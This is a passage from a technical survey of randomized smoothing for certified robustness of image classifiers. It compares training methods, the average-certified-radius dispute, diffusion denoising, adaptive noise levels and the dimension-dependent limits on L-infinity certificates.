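Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so MACER computes R from average softmax scores. On ImageNet it needed 39% less training time than SmoothAdv, and Zhai and colleagues report that it also performed better. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collected the published results, which show that the better method depends on the radius. MACER's certified accuracy is 57% against SmoothAdv's 56% at radius 0.5, but 31% against 37% at 1.5 and 14% against 20%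 at 3.0.

Average softmax scores are also an imperfect stand-in for votes. If a network gives "stop" a score of 0.6 on every noisy copy, the average score is 0.6, which corresponds to a radius of 0.25σ, but the vote is unanimous. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, exploit this by rewarding agreement between copies whatever the confidence. They add to the cross-entropy loss on noisy images the term

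λ · E[CE(F(x + η), F̂(x))],

where F is the network's list of softmax scores, F̂(x) is its average over the noise, and CE is the cross-entropy between the two lists. If F gives the same scores on every copy, f gives the same label on every copy and p_A is 1. The term ignores the correct label, which the ordinary loss already takes into account.

Li and colleagues' stability training compares a network's predictions on noisy copies of an image with its prediction on the clean image, which forces the network to do well on clean images too. This wastes capacity, because a smoothed classifier never runs its base classifier on a clean image. Jeong and Shin found that comparing the predictions on noisy copies with their average instead gave significantly better robustness.

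The consistency term needs only two noisy copies of each image and no adversarial attack. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.1% at radius 0.5 and 37.8% at 1.0, compared with 57.6% and 38.3% for SmoothAdv without extra data. It matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with much less computation. On ImageNet it fell behind at large radii, with 17% at radius 3.0 compared with 20% for SmoothAdv.

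Averaging the scores of several networks also makes votes more consistent, because the networks' errors under noise partly cancel. Yang and colleagues built such ensembles in 2021, as did Horváth and colleagues in 2022. The 2021 ensemble reached a certified accuracy of 39.8% on ImageNet at radius 1.5 and 23.4% at radius 3.0, the highest figures at those radii in Carlini and colleagues' comparison. However, each vote requires running every network in the ensemble.

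### The dispute over average certified radius

Zhai and colleagues ranked networks by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Many later papers did the same. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that the field should abandon ACR. Of the 13 smoothing papers they surveyed from major conferences, seven claimed the best results to date based on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

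They prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough votes. Suppose two classes are equally common, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. A constant classifier is right on half the images, while a second classifier gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image. With 100 votes per image, the second classifier has the slightly larger ACR, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 votes, the constant classifier has the larger ACR, 0.913 against 0.909. At the usual 100,000 votes, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9, while the second classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

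The trick also works on CIFAR-10, where a classifier that returns "cat" for every image has an ACR of 0.38σ at 100,000 votes. At σ = 2.5 its ACR is 0.95, higher than any that Sun and colleagues list for that dataset. Researchers compare methods at the same σ, which makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, about as much as raising it from 0.5 or below to 0.78. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that training methods had come to favour easy images as a result. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, plain noise training gave a standard accuracy of 68.7%, while the five later methods they tested gave between 60.6% and 65.3%. All five had more images with p_A near 0 and more with p_A near 1 than plain noise training did. A face-recognition system trained this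 way could score well and still fail to recognise some people.

The paper tested this diagnosis with a method that favours easy images on purpose. After a warm-up period, the method discards training images with low p_A and shows the network those with a larger radius more often. It also replaces random noise with noise of the same length that makes the network err. This gave the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, for example 0.844 at σ = 1.0 against 0.815 for the best earlier method. On ImageNet it achieved between 85% and 97% of the ACR gain that earlier methods had made over plain noise training.

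Sun and colleagues' own measurements also weaken the criticism. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 9.4% with plain noise training and 27.1% with the best earlier method, which they acknowledge is real progress. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. By that measure, all five later methods beat plain noise training on CIFAR-10 at every radius from 0.5 upwards. The neglect of hard images is a serious problem for someone who must keep σ fixed, but much less so for someone who can choose σ to suit the radius.

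A stronger baseline also shrinks some of the reported gains. Plain noise training in this comparison used four noisy copies of each image per step and reached 50.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 43% in Cohen and colleagues' original work. SmoothAdv reached 57.0%, so about half of its published advantage at that radius disappears.

### Removing the noise before classifying

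All of these methods require someone to train a special classifier for noisy images. In 2020 Salman and four co-authors proposed denoised smoothing, which places a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier:

f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η)).

Denoised smoothing places a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, and the theorem still applies to the combination. But the denoisers were not good enough, and the method certified 33% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 14% at 1.0, compared with the 49% and 37% that Cohen and colleagues had reached by training the classifier on noisy images.

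Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise. During its training, an image x with pixel values from −1 to 1 becomes, at step t,

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · N(0, I),

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The model learns to estimate x from x_t. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two formats differ only by a factor. Multiplying a smoothed input by √a_t makes them match if the variance of the smoothing noise equals (1 − a_t)/a_t.

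The range from −1 to 1 is twice as wide as the range from 0 to 1, so a noise level of σ on the usual scale becomes 2σ for the diffusion model. The right step is therefore the one with

a_t = 1/(1 + 4σ²),

which gives a_t = 0.8 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 for σ = 0.5 and 0.2 for σ = 1.0. To cast one vote, Carlini and colleagues add noise to the image, multiply by √a_t, run the diffusion model once at step t and classify the result. A single diffusion model covers every σ.

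A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps, each of which adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues found that this produced sharper images but lower accuracy than a single step, because the model added details that sometimes belonged to another class. The drop in accuracy seems to come from the fresh noise rather than the repetition. A sampler with 18 steps and no fresh noise raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%. It needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per image, which is a lot of computation when each certificate takes thousands of votes.

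A diffusion model removes noise better than a network trained for that purpose, evidently because it also trains on other noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained denoisers on different ranges of noise and classified the cleaned CIFAR-10 images. For images with σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of a diffusion model.

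On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was 54.3% at radius 1.0 and 71.1% at radius 0.5, where the best earlier method reached 57%. At σ = 0.25, its standard accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 67% for Cohen and colleagues, and the share of correctly labelled images certified at radius 0.5 rose from about 73% to about 86%.

These figures come from much larger models. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT, has 305 million, whereas a ResNet-50 has about 26 million. BEiT was also trained on more images than the standard ImageNet training set contains. Carlini and colleagues did not separate these effects on ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point gain comes from the denoiser.

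They did separate them on CIFAR-10, at radius 0.5:

| Classifier after the diffusion model | Extra data | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on denoised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, 36 million parameters | no | 55.7% | 63.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT), 87 million parameters | yes | 63.0% | 65.5% |

Fine-tuning nearly closes the gap between the two classifiers, reducing the gain from extra data and the larger network from about seven points to less than two. At radius 1.0, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet even scores slightly higher than the larger network, 36.4% to 35.5%.

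At large radii diffusion denoising loses its lead. On ImageNet at radius 3.0 it certified 13.1%, ten points below the 2021 ensemble. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is heavy. They also used only 10,000 votes per ImageNet image, where Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000, and this contributes to the lower result. With σ = 1.0 and α = 0.001, an image reaches radius 3.0 only if at most 3 of 10,000 votes go to other classes. With 100,000 votes, about 100 may do so, which is three times the proportion.

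Later work changed how the noisy images are processed. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing to the denoised image and reports higher certified robustness than eight other methods. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) drop the denoiser and adapt a large pretrained classifier to noisy images by training a small number of added parameters. In the abstract, they claim certified accuracies of over 98% on CIFAR-10 and over 61% on ImageNet but give no radius for either. The CIFAR-10 figure exceeds the 97.9% that Carlini and colleagues' vision transformer scored on images without noise, so it cannot be comparable with results at radius 0.5.

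### Choosing σ for each input

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that when a class occupies a bounded region of input space, the certified radius first rises with σ, then falls to zero as more noisy copies of the input land outside the region. The best σ depends on the size and shape of the region around each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) computed the best σ for CIFAR-10 test images and found values from 0.125 to 1.0.

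Heavy noise also scatters votes over many labels, so CERTIFY's shortcut of setting p_B = 1 − p_A understates the certifiable radius by more. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that bounding p_B separately helps most at large σ. If the top label gets 60% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the shortcut gives a radius of 0.25σ and the full formula gives 0.77σ, before allowing for sampling error.

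The theorem does not apply directly when σ is chosen separately for each image, because it requires the same σ around x and x + δ, and an attacker who alters the image may also alter the choice of σ. Some earlier methods stored the regions in which they had already assigned a σ, so their outputs depended on which images they had processed before.

Sun, Mao and Vechev require only that σ be constant near the input. Suppose the rule that chooses σ gives the same value everywhere within R_σ of x, and ordinary smoothing with that value has a certified radius of R_c at x. The prediction then cannot change within min(R_σ, R_c) of x, because the method there is identical to ordinary smoothing with a fixed σ.

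To establish R_σ, they treat the choice of σ as another classification problem and smooth that too. The estimator is a network whose "labels" are the permitted noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Certifying an image takes three steps:

1. Run CERTIFY on the estimator, using a fixed noise level at least as large as the largest permitted σ. This returns a σ for the image and the radius R_σ within which that choice cannot change.
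2. Run CERTIFY on the image classifier with the chosen σ, which returns a label and the radius R_c.
3. Return the label with the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Each run of CERTIFY has a failure probability of α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α.

Sun, Mao and Vechev train the estimator on images for which they have measured the radius at every permitted σ, using only 100 votes each. The training target gives each σ a weight proportional to exp(R_c), instead of just naming the best σ, because some wrong choices lose more radius than others. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, a wrong choice loses the whole radius, but if the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it loses only 0.1. They also add a version of Jeong and Shin's consistency term to make R_σ larger, and fine-tune the image classifier at the noise levels that the estimator chooses.

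The main comparison is with Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin that tries several noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate.

| Dataset | Radius | Multiscale | σ chosen by the estimator | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 39.2% | 45.3% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 28.5% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 21.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 55.8% | 60.6% | 8.6% |
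| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 48.0% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 30.8% | 33.6% | 9.1% |

The gains are between three and seven percentage points. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, Multiscale is well ahead, with 25.2% against 17.0%.

Sun, Mao and Vechev also ran Carlini and colleagues' method with σ = 0.5 for every image and no fine-tuning. On ImageNet this certified 64.4% at radius 0.5, 52.4% at 1.0 and 34.8% at 1.5, all higher than with the estimator. On CIFAR-10 it also did better at every radius up to 1.25. The adaptive method can lose certified radius on any image, because the estimator sometimes picks the wrong σ and R_σ can be smaller than R_c. However, it lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii, since σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0 with 10,000 votes. The adaptive method took 22.6 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for the fixed σ. A fixed σ is still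 better if the radius that matters is known in advance.

### The highest certified accuracies

The table lists the highest certified accuracy among the methods above, then the best result from a method presented in 2025 or 2026. Sun and colleagues' training on easy images counts as a 2025 method because it was published at a conference that year.

| Dataset | Radius | Highest result | Extra data | Best new method of 2025–2026 | Extra data |
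|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1% (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | yes | 60.6% (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) | yes |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3% (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | yes | 48.0% (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) | yes |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 39.8% (Yang and colleagues, 2021) | no | 37.6% (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | no |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 30.4% (Yang and colleagues, 2021) | no | 27.0% (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | no |
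| ImageNet | 3.0 | 23.4% (Yang and colleagues, 2021) | no | 19.4% (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 81% (Salman and colleagues, 2019) | yes | 69.1% (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.5% (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | yes | 59.3% (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 52.4% (Horváth and colleagues, 2022) | no | 48.3% (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | no |
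| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 39.8% (Yang and colleagues, 2021) | no | 38.9% (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | no |

Lin and colleagues claimed much higher figures in 2026, but the table omits them because their certificates do not describe the vote over noisy copies. Small differences between rows mean little, since the groups used different numbers of votes and test images. Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 for their unmodified vision transformer, while Sun, Mao and Vechev measured 57.0% for a nominally identical system. Their smaller number of votes does not explain a gap this large.

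None of the recent methods holds a record here, and the oldest record dates from 2019. The 2019 record may be partly due to the choice of σ, because Salman and colleagues tested σ = 0.12, which suits small radii, and Carlini and colleagues tested nothing below 0.25. Large pretrained models improved certified accuracy most at radii up to 1.0 on ImageNet. At radius 3.0, the best classifier still certifies less than a quarter of images.

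## From L2 to L-infinity: the question left open in 2019

Every certificate so far limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Much of the research on adversarial examples instead limits the largest change to any one colour value, which is the L-infinity norm. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most standard way to model an attacker and says that changes of 8 and 16 levels out of 255 have received much attention. Gaussian smoothing can certify an L-infinity bound, but only by deriving it from the L2 certificate.

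### Dividing by the square root of the dimension

If no coordinate of a perturbation δ is larger than ε in size, then

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(dε²) = ε√d.

The L-infinity ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of length 2ε. In d dimensions, this cube lies inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d, because ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d‖δ‖∞ for any perturbation δ. A classifier with a certified L2 radius R therefore keeps its label under any change of less than R/√d per coordinate.

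For Gaussian noise, this conversion gives the largest L-infinity radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone, although Salman and colleagues call it naive. The corners of the cube are at distance ε√d from the input. If ε is larger than R/√d, they are further away than R, and by Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed label that changes at a corner. Certifying a larger L-infinity radius would require more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise.

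The square root of d is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. For each L-infinity radius, the table gives the required L2 radius and the smallest σ that could reach it. That σ assumes all 100,000 votes agree, in which case sampling limits the L2 radius to 3.81σ.

| Change per colour value | L2 radius, CIFAR-10 | Smallest σ, CIFAR-10 | L2 radius, ImageNet | Smallest σ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
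| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 6.09 | 1.60 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 12.17 | 3.19 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 | 24.34 | 6.39 |

Certifying robustness to a change of 8/255 on ImageNet would require noise with a standard deviation σ more than three times the distance from black to white, even with a unanimous vote. With a 99-to-1 vote, σ would have to be about 5.2. Keeping σ at 1.00, the highest level that Cohen and colleagues used, would require about 3 × 10³⁴ unanimous votes.

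After conversion to L-infinity, the best ImageNet result at an L2 radius of 0.5, 71.1%, covers changes of only a third of a level per colour value. Image files store whole levels, so an attacker with that limit could not alter the file at all. The best results at radius 1.5 (39.8%) and radius 3.0 (23.4%) cover changes of just under one level and just under two. Salman and colleagues reported 38.2% at 1/255, compared with 28.6% for the networks of Cohen and colleagues. Covering changes of 8/255 would take an L2 radius four times the largest for which the previous section gives an ImageNet result.

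On CIFAR-10, smoothing can certify some images against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, which requires an L2 radius of about 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images at a radius of 1.75, or 25% with extra data. They list 10% for Cohen and colleagues at that radius, the same as a classifier that gives every image the same label.

### CIFAR-10 at two levels per colour value

At 2/255 the conversion beat methods designed for L-infinity. Salman and colleagues chose the network with the highest certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.435 from all they had trained, including those with extra data. It had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a standard accuracy of 86.2%. The next best, a smoothed network by Carmon and colleagues (2019), who had also used unlabelled images, reached a certified accuracy of 63.8%. An ensemble by Wong, Kolter and two co-authors reached 63.6% without smoothing,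 but its standard accuracy was only 64.1%.

Blum and colleagues compared methods without extra data, pre-training or ensembles. They also added a smoothed network of their own, for which they adapted TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019. Salman and colleagues had trained their networks to give the correct label on noisy copies of an altered image. TRADES asks for the correct label on noisy copies of the original image, and then penalizes any disagreement between the original and the altered one:

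loss(f(x + η), c) + β · max over x′ of loss(f(x + η), f(x′ + η)).

Here f is the network's scores, c is the correct label, η is the noise, and x′ ranges over the L2 ball of radius 0.435 around x. A ball of that radius is needed to contain every L-infinity change of up to 2/255. Blum and colleagues set β to 6 and σ to 0.12, and searched for x′ with ten steps of gradient ascent.

The methods they compare against give certificates that hold with certainty. These methods come from Wong, Kolter and co-authors (2018), Mirman and colleagues (2018), Gowal and colleagues (2018), Xiao and colleagues (2019), and Zhang and colleagues (2020).

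| Method | Smoothing | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues, TRADES | yes | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Salman and colleagues, no extra data | yes | 60.8% | 82.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | no | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Wong, Kolter and co-authors (2018) | no | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Mirman and colleagues (2018) | no | 52.2% | 62.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2018) | no | 50.0% | 70.2% |
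| Xiao and colleagues (2019) | no | 45.9% | 61.1% |

TRADES gained 1.8 points of certified accuracy over the earlier smoothed network and lost 3.3 points of standard accuracy. Both smoothed networks used σ = 0.12. At that noise level, the largest radius that sampling can certify is 0.457, only slightly above the 0.435 needed, so an image reaches 0.435 only if at most three of 100,000 votes go to other labels.

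Blum and colleagues found none of these figures impressive, including their own. They give 70% as an example of the robust accuracy that security-critical work would need, and no method reached it even at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. Later progress in L2 carries over to L-infinity, but it has not been dramatic. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% accuracy at L2 radius 0.5, which implies at least 65.5% at L-infinity radius 2/255, and probably a little more.

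### Why higher resolution does not help

The division by √d looks like a penalty on large images, but large images also tolerate more noise. In Proposition 7 of Cohen and colleagues, averaging 2 × 2 blocks of pixels lets both σ and R double when the side length doubles. With m × m blocks, an image with m times the side length can take noise of mσ and has a certified L2 radius of mR. The number of coordinates grows from d to m²d, and the L-infinity radius becomes

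mR/√(m²d) = R/√d,

which is what it was before. Added resolution neither helps nor hurts.

For this construction, the true L-infinity robustness does not change either. An attack that changes each value of the large image by at most ε changes every block average by at most ε, so it gives an attack of no greater size on the small image. Conversely, copying the change to each pixel of the small image onto every pixel of the matching block gives an attack of the same size on the large image.

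Noise with σ = 3.19 still leaves some information in an ImageNet picture. The picture is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 picture, so averaging it over 7 × 7 blocks leaves a 32 × 32 picture with σ = 0.46, the same noise that CIFAR-10 needs for a change of 8/255. But the classifier would have to distinguish a thousand classes using little more than this small, noisy picture, and the hummingbird that Cohen and colleagues used as an illustration was already hard to make out at 56 × 56 pixels and σ = 0.5.

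Proposition 7 gives only a lower bound on the noise a classifier can tolerate. A classifier that also used the finer detail might tolerate somewhat more than m times the noise, and its L-infinity radius would then grow with resolution.

Blum and colleagues tested the proportions on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64. They raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and increased the L2 radius used in training by the same factors. The certified accuracy curves looked alike at all three sizes. The averaging argument predicts roughly this result for enlarged images, which contain no more detail than the originals. The experiment therefore does not show whether photographs taken at a higher resolution would do better.

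### What heavy noise costs a classifier

At a fixed resolution, a much larger L-infinity radius requires a larger σ, which makes the vote less reliable. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* measures this effect on CIFAR-10, with networks trained at each noise level up to 3.00. The table gives the mean certified L2 radius over the images the classifier labels correctly and over all images, with mistakes counted as zero. It also gives the accuracy on the worst and best of the ten classes.

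| σ | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

Dividing the second mean by the first gives the overall accuracy, which falls from about 82% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at 1.00 and 18% at 3.00. The mean radius over all images peaks at 0.51, equivalent to 2.3 levels per colour value, and falls with more noise. Covering a change of 8/255 in every colour value requires a radius of 1.74. The average for correctly labelled images reaches that radius only at σ = 3.00, where the classifier is wrong on more than four in five images.

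The losses also vary widely between classes. At σ = 0.12 the classifier recognizes 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles, and at σ = 1.00 it recognizes 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Average accuracy over the whole test set doesn't show these differences, which would matter to a user who needs good accuracy on one of the weaker classes.

A one-dimensional example, adapted from the paper with numbers filled in, shows how noise can ruin accuracy on one class even when the training is perfect. Half the data lie at 0 and belong to class 1. Class 2 has 45% of the data at −a and 5% at a point far to the right. Without noise, the classes are easy to separate. With noise, the noisy copies of the points at 0 and −a overlap, and the best classifier for noisy data favours class 1 in the overlap because 50% of the data come from 0 and only 45% from −a. The boundary moves left as σ grows and passes −a once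 σ exceeds about 2.2a. The smoothed classifier then labels all the points at −a as class 1, so accuracy on class 2 falls to 10% while accuracy on class 1 stays at 100%.

Training on clean images instead makes the problem much worse. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, at least eight of the ten classes had 0% accuracy, while one had 98%. The network gave nearly every noisy image the same label. On ImageNet, at least three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy.

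*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) examines which classifiers smoothing and noise training can still produce, and concludes that smoothing trades accuracy for certification. The slope bound in the second proof of the radius suggests the same tradeoff. A class's share of the vote cannot rise from 10% to 90% over a distance shorter than 2.56σ, so heavy noise rules out any classifier that switches confidently between nearby images.

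### The conjecture about other noise

Much of this noise seems to be wasted. On CIFAR-10, the cube of permitted L-infinity changes fills less than one part in 10⁹⁰⁰ of the L2 ball that encloses it. A certificate for 8/255 obtained by conversion therefore covers a vast number of perturbations the attacker is not allowed to make. For example, it covers turning one pixel from black to white, which changes three colour values by 255 levels each and has an L2 length of 1.73. On ImageNet, it covers turning a 7 × 7 patch from black to white.

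Gaussian smoothing cannot remove this excess, because the set of perturbations it certifies is always an L2 ball. Another noise distribution would certify a different set, which for some distributions might be closer to a cube. Cohen and colleagues raised this possibility in their introduction and conclusion. They suspected that other distributions, not yet known, would give similarly natural guarantees for other sets of perturbations, such as general L_p balls.

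They offered no proof, but Lecuyer and colleagues had already obtained an L1 certificate from Laplace noise, and later in 2019 Lee and colleagues used discrete noise to certify robustness in L0, which counts how many coordinates the attacker changes. But both norms have p below 2. For L-infinity, proofs that appeared from February 2020 onwards showed that no choice of noise can certify large radii in high dimension from the vote shares alone.

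## February 2020: proofs that L-infinity radii shrink with dimension

Two groups independently proved this limit on L-infinity radii in February 2020. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of noise that treats every pixel separately, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Blum and colleagues proved the same dependence on d for noise of any shape, but with a much weaker constant. A third group proved a related limit that month by a different method.

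Both proofs use the fact that a black-box certificate must hold for every base classifier that could have produced the votes. A claimed radius is therefore invalid if the smoothed label of one such classifier changes within that radius.

### Brightening every pixel

Kumar and colleagues' first theorem concerns i.i.d. noise, which is drawn independently for every coordinate from the same distribution. That distribution must be continuous and symmetric about zero, with a finite standard deviation σ. The attack brightens the picture slightly by adding the same small amount ε to every colour value, so its L-infinity norm is ε.

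The base classifier in the proof depends only on the sum of all the colour values. Let S be the sum of the d noise values in one noisy copy. S has mean zero, and its standard deviation is σ√d because variances of independent variables add. The attack moves the sum by dε, so this shift grows in proportion to d, while the noise meant to hide it grows only as √d.

Suppose first that there are only two classes, the winner c_A and its rival c_B. Let f return c_A if the sum has risen by at most t, and c_B otherwise, with t chosen so that P[S ≤ t] = p_A. Brightening the picture adds dε to the sum, so c_A's share of the vote becomes P[S ≤ t − dε]. Since S is symmetric about zero, c_A loses its majority once dε exceeds t, so no certificate can extend past ε = t/d.

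It remains to limit t. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, gives

P[|S| ≥ t] ≤ dσ²/t².

By symmetry half of that probability lies on the upper side, and the upper side is where f returns c_B. So 1 − p_A ≤ dσ²/(2t²), and t is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)). Dividing by d gives

R_∞ ≤ σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

When other labels receive votes too, f returns c_B only above a second, higher threshold, and it returns those other labels in between. The same steps then give Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 1:

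R_∞ ≤ σ/(2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For other norms, only the size of the attack changes. A perturbation that adds ε to all d coordinates has L_p norm εd^(1/p), so the largest certifiable L_p radius is O(d^(1/p − 1/2)) for a fixed σ and fixed votes. This bound does not depend on d at p = 2, and it falls as d^(−1/4) at p = 4 and as d^(−1/2) for L-infinity.

In a two-way vote, dividing the Gaussian L2 radius by √d gives a certified L-infinity radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. Other i.i.d. noise can improve on this by at most a constant factor, which Theorem 1 bounds at about 2.1 for a 75-to-25 vote and about 3.0 for a 99-to-1 vote.

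Most of that room comes from the looseness of Chebyshev's inequality. For any fixed noise distribution, S/(σ√d) approaches a standard normal variable as d grows, by the central limit theorem, so t/d approaches the Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. Noise could only beat this radius if its distribution changed shape as d grew, for example by leaving almost every pixel nearly clean and adding large noise to a few. But a different base classifier could then detect the attack from the nearly clean pixels.

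### A sharper bound for lopsided votes

Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound when p_A is close to 1. At p_A = 0.999 it allows a radius of 22.4σ/√d, while the radius for Gaussian noise is 3.09σ/√d. Kumar and colleagues' second theorem uses a Chernoff bound instead, which gives a much lower cap for such p_A. The theorem applies to generalized Gaussian noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q). The Gaussian has q = 2, the Laplace distribution has q = 1, and the noise approaches a uniform distribution as q grows.

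The argument runs as follows for q of at least 1, with constants chosen for simplicity. For any s > 0, S reaches t only if exp(sS) reaches exp(st), so Markov's inequality gives

P[S ≥ t] ≤ exp(−st) · (E[exp(sz)])^d,

where z is the noise on one coordinate. For these distributions E[exp(sz)] is at most exp(σ²s²) as long as s ≤ 1/σ. Choosing s = t/(2dσ²) turns the right-hand side into exp(−t²/(4dσ²)). Since P[S ≥ t] is 1 − p_A, this means t ≤ 2σ√(d ln(1/(1 − p_A))), and the brightening attack gives

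R_∞ ≤ 2σ√(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d).

(The step fails only if 1 − p_A is smaller than e^(−d), which no sample could ever establish.)

At p_A = 0.999 the cap is now 5.3σ/√d. As p_A approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) behaves like √(2 ln(1/(1 − p_A))), so the cap approaches √2 times the Gaussian radius. Plain Gaussian noise is therefore the best choice for L-infinity within this family, up to a constant factor. When p_A is below about 0.96, the Chebyshev cap is lower than this one.

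### Uniform noise does worse

Kumar and colleagues proved that noise drawn uniformly from a cube does much worse than Gaussian noise against L-infinity attacks in high dimension, even though the attacker's perturbations also fill a cube. For a cube of fixed size, the largest certifiable L_p radius is O(d^(1/p − 1)), which is O(1/d) for L-infinity.

The reason is that a cube has sharp edges. Let every noise value be uniform between −b and b. Brightening the picture by ε moves the cube, and Blum and colleagues' appendix gives the exact share of the old cube that the new one still covers:

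(1 − ε/2b)^d.

The chance that any one coordinate lands outside the shared part is tiny. But there are 150,528 coordinates, and a single value outside the shared part is enough for the base classifier to identify the picture.

With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, b is about 0.87. A 99-to-1 vote is safe only while the two cubes share more than 51% of their volume. The largest certifiable change is therefore about 0.002 levels out of 255. Gaussian noise certifies a change nearly 400 times larger from the same vote. To certify a fixed ε with uniform noise, b must grow in proportion to d, whereas with Gaussian noise σ needs to grow only as √d.

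For noise that is uniform in an L1 ball of fixed size, the bound is O(1/d) in every L_p norm. Much of this decline comes from the noise growing weaker as d increases, because the standard deviation of each coordinate is only about √2/d times the ball's radius. Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 to support their theory.

### From robustness to overlapping noise

The brightening argument depends on the noise being independent across pixels. Suppose instead that each noisy copy were brightened or darkened as a whole by a large random amount, with a little separate noise on every pixel. The sum of the noise values would then grow in proportion to d, as the attack's effect on the sum does, and would mask the attack. In a later comparison with Kumar and colleagues' theorems, Blum and colleagues stress that their own hold for arbitrary distributions, including correlated noise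 of this kind.

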